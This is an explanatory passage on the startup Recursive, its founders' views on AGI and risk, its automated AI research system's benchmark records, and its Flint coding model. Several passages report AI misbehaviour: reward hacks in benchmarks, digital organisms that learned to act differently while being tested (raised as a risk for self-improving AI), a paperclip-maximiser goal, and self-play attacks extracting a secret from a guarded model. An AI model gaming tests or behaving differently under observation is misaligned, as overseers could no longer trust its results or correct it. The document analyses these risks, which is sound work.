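The calculation depends on the owner recognising a bad plan. If the plan is too complicated to follow and the owner approves or rejects it by tossing a coin, asking is worth only half of 10, or 5, and the robot should go ahead without asking. A system that does research beyond human understanding would often be in this position. This is a practical reason for what Tim Rocktäschel and his colleagues demand, that open-ended systems keep their discoveries understandable.

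### "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

Norvig's best-known paper is a short essay from 2009, written with his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira. They argued that simple models with a lot of data usually beat elaborate models with less. Linguists had long worked with the Brown Corpus, a carefully labelled collection of a million words. In 2006 Google released counts of short word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times as much, though this text was unlabelled and full of errors.

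The difference in size matters because most phrases are rare. Suppose a translation program has to choose between "strong tea" and "powerful tea", and the trillion words contain the first 100,000 times and the second 1,000 times (these numbers are invented). The program can pick "strong" from the counts alone. A million words would contain the phrases an average of 0.1 and 0.001 times, so the program would most likely find neither and have to rely on a rule that someone wrote. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira noted that speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already produce examples of them every day. They advised researchers to look for methods that could learn from such unlabelled material.

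The main objection to this approach came from the linguist Noam Chomsky. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011, he said that researchers who used statistics to imitate language counted a good approximation of the data as success and were not trying to understand anything. He had been making a related argument since 1957, when he wrote that a statistical model could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, because neither had ever occurred. Norvig replied in an essay that he later published as "Colorless green ideas learn furiously". He cited a test by Pereira in which a simple statistical model, trained on newspaper text, gave the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher.

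Norvig has won the practical part of this argument, since language models now write fluently after learning mostly from unlabelled text. Chomsky's complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss. Nobody can derive a theory of grammar from a model's billions of weights, and research software that finds improvements by trial and error may have the same problem. It could collect changes that work but that neither people nor the software can explain.

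The success of language models still surprised Norvig in November 2025, when Digital Disruption published *AGI Is Here*, an interview with him. In it, he recalls that as a student in 1980 he expected grammar and word meanings to be the manageable part of language, and working out what goes on in a reader's head to be the hard part. Language models start with very little built in and learn from billions of words, and he says almost nobody expected this to be enough.

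He also gives an example of what is missing from such data. When Google was considering buying ITA, an airline travel company, an old colleague there told him that Google's programmers could quickly build 90% of what ITA had. The rest was a long list of odd time zones, fees and national rules that nobody had written down. Norvig thought an agent might discover such exceptions by acting in the world, but in late 2025 he estimated that this was about a generation away. Agents have improved quickly since then, and his estimate already looks too cautious.

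### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In October 2023, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, took a bolder position in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common but loosely defined name for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They acknowledged that those models invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong. But earlier programs had each done one job, such as playing Go, while the new ones could attempt almost anything a user described.

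Norvig has since compared language models with ENIAC, an American computer from 1945. ENIAC was huge and slow and had almost no memory, but in principle it could carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. He says language models crossed a similar threshold in about 2022, and that everything since has been improvement.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing the essay to the 1960s belief that computer vision could be solved in a summer. After an essay in Nature made a similar claim, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus developed his main objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which argues that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Support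 for the claim extends beyond engineers. Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, also concluded that existing language models count as AGI.

Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. Norvig is right if it means able to attempt any task. If it means dependable on unfamiliar tasks, the models of 2023 fell well short, though the case for today's models is much stronger. The comparison with ENIAC also shows how little generality guarantees. ENIAC could run any program, but people had to write the programs, and it did not design its successor. Recursive has to answer whether a general system can design its successor well, and Norvig's essay doesn't settle that question.

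### Norvig on sudden change and on risk

Norvig does not expect a "hard takeoff", in which one team's model doubles in ability in a week, then in a day, then in an hour, and leaves everyone else behind. He told Digital Disruption that the top laboratories had stayed close together and that he expected this to continue. He says people would have called the smartphone a miracle if it had replaced the library overnight, but it arrived slowly and they got used to it.

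Norvig's evidence is partly economic. On a chart of American output over the past century, he can see the Depression and the Second World War, but not the arrival of the personal computer. In the 1980s people predicted that spreadsheets would eliminate most accountants. Adding up columns turned out to be a small part of the job, and accountants still had to decide which column an expense belonged in.

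This is reasonable evidence about earlier tools, but Norvig thinks AI may be different because current systems are the first that can help turn a half-understood problem into a precise one. If he is right, the personal computer is a poor guide to AI's effects. Economists and AI researchers at a meeting he attended disagreed about economic growth some 20 years ahead. Their median forecast was about 10%, with answers ranging from 1,000% to the destruction of civilization.

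Norvig believes the good from AI will outweigh the bad, but he expects real harm. He worries about technology that lets small groups do more damage, as cheap drones have done in war, and about digital goods concentrating wealth in a few hands. He is less worried than many people about AI-written misinformation, because plenty of cheap human labour is already available to write it and the hard part is spreading it. He thinks governments react too slowly to oversee AI on their own. He would consider certifying the engineers who build the most powerful models, and he has joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical goods when the public was afraid of electrocution.

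Norvig appears to have said nothing in public about Recursive. The interview came out about a month before the company's reported incorporation, and his website lists many organisations he has advised, but not Recursive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much influence he has there, or whether his doubts about a sudden takeoff have affected its plans.

### Clune's reasons for building it

Clune co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science*, led by Yoshua Bengio, that called for making AI safety a priority. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it. He gives three reasons for going ahead.

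His first reason is that he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases, give everyone an almost free personal education and provide enough resources for people without further damaging ecosystems. He also thinks someone will certainly build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. His last reason is that the same methods can make AI safer by finding its faults.

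Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the essay leaves open whether it is better for superintelligence to arrive sooner and which actions would help most. Both criticisms are fair. Clune compares a world with superintelligence to a world without it, but a company that tries to speed up AI research mainly affects when superintelligence arrives.

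An invented example shows why the timing needs a separate argument. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that wipes out all the benefits, and waiting two years to do more safety work lowers that risk to 8%.

| Years of benefit that count | Build now | Wait two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next 50 | 0.90 × 50 = 45.0 | 0.92 × 48 = 44.2 |
| The next 1,000 | 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.92 × 998 = 918 |

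The expected benefits are large in every case, so Clune's first reason holds. But someone should build now if they care mostly about people alive today, and wait if they give equal weight to distant generations. The answer also depends on how much two years of safety work would reduce the risk, which Clune does not estimate.

Clune's second reason also weakens his first. If someone will build the technology anyway, the cures will come anyway, and he can't count them as a benefit of his own decision. That decision should be judged by the difference it makes, which might be a safer design or a faster race. He may well make the design safer, but he could also work on safety at a university, test other companies' models or advise governments full time, and the essay does not explain why founding a company with $650 million is better. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritize safety and expand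 that work as its systems become more powerful, but he does not name a point at which the company would slow down or stop.

The argument about finding faults has the most evidence. Besides Rainbow Teaming, Clune cites Automated Capability Discovery, which he worked on with Cong Lu and Shengran Hu. It uses one language model to invent tasks that test what another can and cannot do. He also cites Foundation Model Self-Play, in which language models write competing programs. One experiment was a game in which attacking programs tried to get a secret out of a guarded language model. They broke through six levels of defence, and the system then wrote patches for the weaknesses they had used.

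Clune also co-wrote a 2020 collection of surprises from digital evolution, which shows how such tests can fail. In one experiment, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stay still during it, then reproduced quickly afterwards. This happened because selection favoured whatever passed the test, not because the organisms intended to deceive anyone. A self-improving AI system that must pass a safety test after every change could come under the same pressure.

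### Socher's case for the defender

Socher's argument is about attackers who use AI to design a virus or break into computers. The usual view is that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time, so cheaper intelligence makes things worse. Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, argues that the opposite will happen. If a defender has a budget B and it costs c to find and fix one weakness, the number of weaknesses the defender can fix is

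N = B / c

As AI gets cheaper, c falls towards zero and N rises until it covers every weakness the system has, leaving the attacker nothing to find. Socher believes that defenders will usually have more money, because far more people want to prevent a deadly virus than to make one.

In a simplified example, a system has 40,000 weaknesses, the defender has $10 million and the attacker has $100,000. Each attempt by the attacker costs the same as a fix, and both sides choose weaknesses at random.

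| Cost per weakness | Defender fixes | Left open | Attacker tries | Attacker's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| $500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 | Almost 100% |
| $260 | About 38,500 | About 1,500 | About 385 | Almost 100% |
| $250 | 40,000 | 0 | 400 | 0% |

Socher's logic works, but a defender gains little safety until the last few weaknesses are fixed. Fixing 96% of them makes the defender hardly any safer than fixing a quarter. His argument therefore requires an almost perfect defence, which depends on several premises.

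One is that the number of weaknesses is fixed. Socher puts the number of viable viruses at about 40,000, but his source is an analysis by an AI agent from You.com, the company he runs, which is weak support for a claim about biology. In software, every update can add new faults. A defender with very cheap tests could check each update before releasing it, so this alone doesn't refute Socher. Combinations are a bigger problem, because two faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and even a finite number of faults can have far too many combinations to check. With 40,000 faults, there are about 800 million pairs and 10.7 trillion groups of three. At one cent each, checking the pairs would cost $8 million and checking the groups of three about $107 billion.

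Socher also assumes that a defender can fix every known weakness, but there is still no vaccine for HIV, which scientists identified in 1983. Suppose 40 of the 40,000 weaknesses, or one in a thousand, can't be fixed. At $250 an attempt, the attacker in the example tries 400 weaknesses and has a 33% chance of finding one of the 40. If the cost falls to $25, the attacker can try 4,000 and the chance rises above 98%. So if even a few weaknesses can't be fixed, cheaper intelligence helps the attacker, the opposite of what Socher expects.

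The last difficulty is time, because an attacker needs to find a weakness and use it, while a defender has to find it, write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install an update. If attackers need 60 days to turn a newly announced fault into a working attack, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though its software is no worse than before.

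Vaccines take longer still. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December because of the time needed for trials and manufacturing. Intelligence was clearly a small part of the cost for vaccines, whereas Socher assumes it makes up most of the cost of a defence. If the other costs are $300 per weakness, the defender in the example can fix only 33,333 of the 40,000 weaknesses, even when intelligence is free.

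The argument is strongest for software, where a fix is just more code. Norvig makes a similar case in the Digital Disruption interview, saying that attackers succeed because programs are full of holes, and that AI could find those holes by reading a million lines of code that no person fully understands. He adds that he is not a security expert and is passing on what experts have told him. But DebateUS quotes a May 2026 article in which Tobias Adrian and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund warned that cyberattacks could threaten financial stability if attackers' abilities outpace defences.

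Socher thinks publicly available models improve defenders' chances, because both sides then have similar tools and defenders can predict what attackers will try. Russell, Norvig's co-author, disagrees strongly. He told ERR Novaator that within a year, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become capable enough that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the files, so he wants locks built into the chips. Norvig used to have doubts about open models too, and wanted a record of dangerous requests. He now thinks it is too late to do anything about open models. If installing fixes is the slow step, Russell has the better argument, because attackers with the same tools could strike before defenders finish installing them.

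Socher's formula also leaves out the danger most specific to Recursive, that the AI system itself pursues the wrong goal. A defender who uses a superintelligence to test everything has to be able to trust it. In his Thought Economics interview, Socher dismisses this worry as a mixture of superintelligence and "super stupidity". He argues that the machine in the well-known thought experiment, which destroys humanity to make paperclips, would realise nobody was left to buy them if it were clever. But the machine's goal is to make paperclips, not to sell them, and more intelligence would make it better at that goal without changing it. Similarly, a cleverer version of the vacuum cleaner in Norvig's textbook would only get faster at dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

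## The team's first joint results

Recursive published its first results on 11 June 2026, about a month after its launch. Its automated AI research system had set records on three benchmarks. They measure how well a small language model can be trained, how fast it can be trained, and how efficiently code runs on graphics processors. In October the company released Flint, a programming model that the system helped build.

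### How the research system works

People give the system a goal, such as lowering a model's error. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. Socher and his colleagues wrote in the June announcement that the system follows many lines of research at once, keeps useful findings from earlier experiments and combines the most promising branches. This resembles the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and they credit open-ended algorithms and "previous work by our team and others".

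The results are much harder to trace to particular founders. In his July talk, Socher described the work as a collaboration with people at Recursive, You.com and AIX Ventures, and said that some of his slides came from Rocktäschel. Socher's three jobs therefore overlap in the research too. He also said that nobody on the team had spent a career writing code for graphics processors, so the record in that area probably depended less on any founder's specialist skill than the other two did.

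Before the system counts a better score as progress, it checks for two kinds of false success. One is a reward hack, which exploits a flaw in the test. For example, a program meant to do a calculation quickly might return a stored answer instead.

The other is luck, because a network starts from random weights and two runs of the same training program give slightly different scores. Suppose the scores typically vary by 0.001, and the system tries 100 changes that do nothing (these numbers are invented). The best of the 100 will look about 0.0025 better than the original program. If the system runs that change ten more times with different random starts, the average will usually be within about 0.0003 of the true value, and the false improvement disappears. Recursive used ten random starts to measure the record it was trying to beat on NanoChat.

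### The three records

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds to reach a fixed level of error | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 small programs (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap |

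NanoChat Autoresearch comes from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who wrote the *World of Bits* paper with Tim Shi. Karpathy gave an AI agent a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and let the agent experiment overnight. Several dozen people then continued the work with hundreds of agents in a public project, autoresearch@home. Recursive's system started from the same program as Karpathy's agent and took a little over a day or two.

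Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the next piece of text a probability p, that piece costs −log₂ p bits. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes, and a byte is roughly one English letter:

BPB = (1/N) Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of bytes and xᵢ is the i-th piece. A five-letter word with a probability of 1 in 8 costs 3 bits, or 0.6 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of words makes models comparable even if they cut text into different pieces.

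The measure also gives the limit on how far a program can compress text using the model. A program using the previous best model could compress a million bytes of text to about 117,150 bytes, compared with about 113,860 using Recursive's.

The last few hundredths of the NanoChat score are hard to gain, so the 2.8% reduction there is a bigger achievement than the 2.8% reduction on the speedrun, which is measured in time. Recursive's program reached the score from Karpathy's overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the best autoresearch@home program. If the older program needed four minutes to get there, the new one would need just over three.

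Two choices by the researchers affect the comparison. They removed what they considered minor reward hacks from the public record before measuring it. This was reasonable, but it meant that a competitor decided what counted as cheating. They also searched on Nvidia's H100 processor and measured the result on the newer B200. The improvements held on the B200, which suggests that the system hadn't merely tuned its program to a single chip.

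### What the system changed

The winning NanoChat program combined many changes to the network's layout, its optimizer and its compiler settings. One of the biggest gains came from giving the model a better memory for short phrases. The original program already had a table that supplied an extra vector for each piece of text. Recursive's system added tables for pairs and triples of pieces. In simplified form, if the last three pieces are a, b and c, and v is a vector the network has computed for c, the network uses

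v′ = v + g₂E₂[h₂(b, c)] + g₃E₃[h₃(a, b, c)]

E₂ and E₃ are the tables, and g₂ and g₃ are learned numbers that control how much of each to add. With 10,000 possible pieces, there would be 100 million pairs and a trillion triples, far too many for a table. A hash function, h₂ or h₃, assigns each combination to one of a limited number of rows, so some combinations share a row. Looking up a row takes almost no computing, so a model with only five minutes to train can learn common phrases this way and use its other weights for something harder.

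Socher was fair to say that this idea went beyond adjusting settings, but it is not as novel as he suggested. Norvig and his colleagues praised counts of short word sequences in 2009, and Facebook's fastText program hashed such sequences into a table in 2016. The new part is probably where the system attached the tables and how it controlled them.

The researchers also tried a much worse starting point, a plain transformer with a standard optimizer. The system lowered its score from 1.059 to 0.9344, an improvement of nearly 12%. That beats the public record of 0.9372, but by little enough to call it a tie. It is still much worse than the 0.9109 that the system reached from Karpathy's program, so people's earlier design choices seem to have helped.

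Socher and his colleagues point out that the language models inside the system may already contain knowledge of many public techniques, including some from autoresearch@home, so the experiment doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them independently. It does show that the system can choose a set of techniques that work well together, which is a large part of an AI engineer's job.

### Whether it outperformed "years of human optimization"

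In Amazon's July announcement of its contract with Recursive, Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". The claim refers mainly to the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model fastest to a loss of 3.28. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 27 equally likely pieces of text. The original program took 45 minutes. By May 2025 people had cut the time to about 3 minutes over 21 records, and by June 2026 it was 79.7 seconds.

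Recursive's system took off another 2.2 seconds. Over two years, people, often with help from AI, had already made the program about 34 times as fast, and the system raised that to about 35 times.

The competition's pace gives a better idea of the gain. The time fell from 180 seconds to 79.7 in 13 months, an average of about 6% a month, so a 2.8% reduction equals about two weeks of progress. Each further second is harder to remove, so the pace had probably slowed by 2026 and the true figure may be a month or two. "Years" therefore gives the wrong impression, though the gain is still impressive for software that, by Socher's account, needed only a short time.

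With so many people and agents competing, somebody has probably since beaten the June time. That matters less than whether Recursive's system can keep finding improvements. The company published the winning programs, which lets others check them but also gives competitors a better place to start.

SOL-ExecBench is an Nvidia benchmark for kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of a larger calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the hardware's theoretical best performance. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, closing about 18% of the gap to the optimum of 1. Socher said that the gains covered every category of kernel, and that his team had worked with Nvidia to rule out reward hacks. Nvidia is an investor in Recursive, but it has good reason to prevent cheating on its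 own benchmark.

This may be the most useful of the three results. A faster kernel, if correct, gives the same answer for less money wherever people use it. The two training results may not carry over from small models to large ones. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* expresses a similar doubt about the speedrun. The company's researchers gave 18 leading language models the related task of improving the optimizer, and ran 153 attempts lasting up to eight days each. They valued the quick feedback but had no strong conviction that the resulting methods would scale to real model training.

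Their experiment also suggests a way to measure what Recursive's software contributes. For a fair test, researchers would give an ordinary coding agent the same language model and computing budget as Recursive's software, repeat the search several times and compare the averages. The comparison with autoresearch@home is only a rough substitute, because its many participants had different machines and budgets.

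### Improvement and self-improvement

Socher does not count the June results as recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense that NDTV reported at the company's launch. In July he told an audience of engineers that many people considered the NanoChat runs RSI. He called them a weak form of it, but said that a system that improves a small, separate model is "not actual RSI".

His stricter definition has three parts. The system must recognise its own shortcomings. It must have access to everything that makes it work, from the first training on text to the later reinforcement learning and the software around the model. It must also use what it learns to update all of this in its next version. Socher calls the first part "self awareness", but a program could meet it without being conscious, by keeping a good record of its failures, as the system in *Hyperagents* did.

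The June experiments fall short mainly on the third part. The NanoChat model is far too small to run the research system, so improving it did not improve the next round of research. Faster kernels are a partial exception because they can reduce the computing time later experiments need. But people would have to install them, and they would not make the language model that proposes the ideas any smarter.

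Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with Recursive's records, because it measures how much real research AI does, while the records measure how well a system does on three chosen problems. Unlike Recursive's June results, Anthropic's work feeds into its next model.

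John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the newspaper that earlier attempts by Karpathy and others to have AI models train new ones had brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. That description fits the first two June records well. But thirty successive cuts of 2.8% would reduce training time by 57%, if the system could keep finding them.

### The contract with Amazon

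The experiments behind the June results each used little computing. Larger ones will need far more, which is why Recursive signed a $410 million contract with Amazon Web Services in July. Amazon gets no shares in Recursive, according to Forkast, and Socher expects the contract to be among the smallest of its kind that the company signs in the next few years. Larger contracts would require much more money, because this one leaves only $240 million of the launch funding, before any other costs.

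At a hypothetical price of $4 an hour for one graphics processor, $410 million would buy 102.5 million hours, enough for more than 1.2 billion five-minute, single-processor NanoChat runs. It would cover only about 610 experiments that each used 1,000 processors for a week.

Jason Bennett, an Amazon executive, said the contract would turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". This is possible only if most experiments don't depend on each other. For 90 days of work to fit into 3, experiments that must wait for earlier results can take up no more than 3 of the original 90 days, however many computers Recursive rents. But the system chooses each new experiment based on previous ones. Although it already follows many separate ideas at once, doing so can't speed up a long chain of discoveries that depend on each other.

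Socher also said that the system's advantage would compound as it ran on its own. The June results are three separate improvements, so they provide no evidence of compounding.

### Flint

Recursive released its first model, Flint, on 21 October 2026. It writes computer programs and is small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that "our small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months, so the work cannot have started before late June. By then Socher was calling the automated research system the Eureka Machine.

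Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights and it uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The Eureka Machine began with a design with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time. After trying other arrangements, it arrived at 40 billion weights with 2.5 billion active. The larger total lets the model store more, and using fewer weights at a time makes it faster.

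The active part matters because a laptop spends much of its time reading weights from memory. At the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 2.5 billion weights take up 5 gigabytes. Apple's M4 Pro chip can read about 270 gigabytes a second, which limits it to 54 pieces of text a second. At 4 bits per weight, the limit rises to 216. Flint produces more than 125 a second on that chip.

Storing weights in 4 bits makes them less precise and can make a model worse. Engineers usually keep the output layer, which scores every possible next piece of text, at higher precision. The Eureka Machine compressed this layer too, because it made up a large share of the weights Flint has to read. To recover the lost quality, the system had the compressed model generate answers and trained it to match the probabilities that the 16-bit version gave for them. This nearly halved the training steps compared with the company's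 baseline method. The final model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version across the company's benchmarks.

Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, quotes Socher as saying that compression reduced Flint's size by 71%. The 16-bit version would take up about 80 gigabytes and the compressed one about 23. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026) describes a trial by Wired magazine on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory, which could hold only the compressed version. Nvidia found that the Eureka Machine's kernels made Flint 55% faster on Nvidia's small computers without changing the model. This result builds directly on the June kernel work and shows that the system's methods work in a product as well as on a leaderboard.

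On programming benchmarks, Flint scored 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, according to Infobae. The last figure is surprising, since the original SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder than Verified. Recursive claims the best results in a narrow category, mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion weights. The company advises users to split complex jobs into smaller ones because Flint may need more guidance than the large commercial models.

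How much of Flint the Eureka Machine built is less clear. Socher told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process. The company wrote on its own page that the system "helped develop nearly every part", which is a weaker claim, since an AI system could help with every part while people made most of the important decisions. The kernels and the compression method are the best evidence of the Eureka Machine's contribution, because both were compared with something else.

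Flint comes closer to self-improvement than the June results did, because the Eureka Machine worked on a complete language model that can write code. The system would be improving itself if Flint or a successor ran the Eureka Machine and did better research than the model it replaced. Recursive describes this as its aim and calls Flint the starting point. Flint is a laptop model that needs its tasks broken up, so it is unlikely to take over the research, and the system probably still depends on larger models that other companies trained.

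At the launch in May, Socher promised consumer products within quarters, and Flint met that schedule by arriving five months later. But people can download and change it for free, so its release is little evidence of whether Recursive can earn money.

### Human control and the team since launch

The release also revived the argument about risk. Several bills in the United States Congress would ban recursive self-improvement. According to Infobae, Socher dismissed the fears as science fiction and said the system that built Flint could not escape human control. He wants the Eureka Machine to achieve full recursive self-improvement while supervised by people who can interrupt it. This supervision depends on people noticing a problem in time, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

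Recursive had hardly grown by late July, though it had a head of operations, Vanita Nemali, and a communications lead, Julia La Roche. It was still advertising jobs in October. None of the eight founders appears to have left by early December 2026. Reports of Flint's release still described Jeff Clune as both a co-founder and a professor, which is further evidence that he kept his university post.
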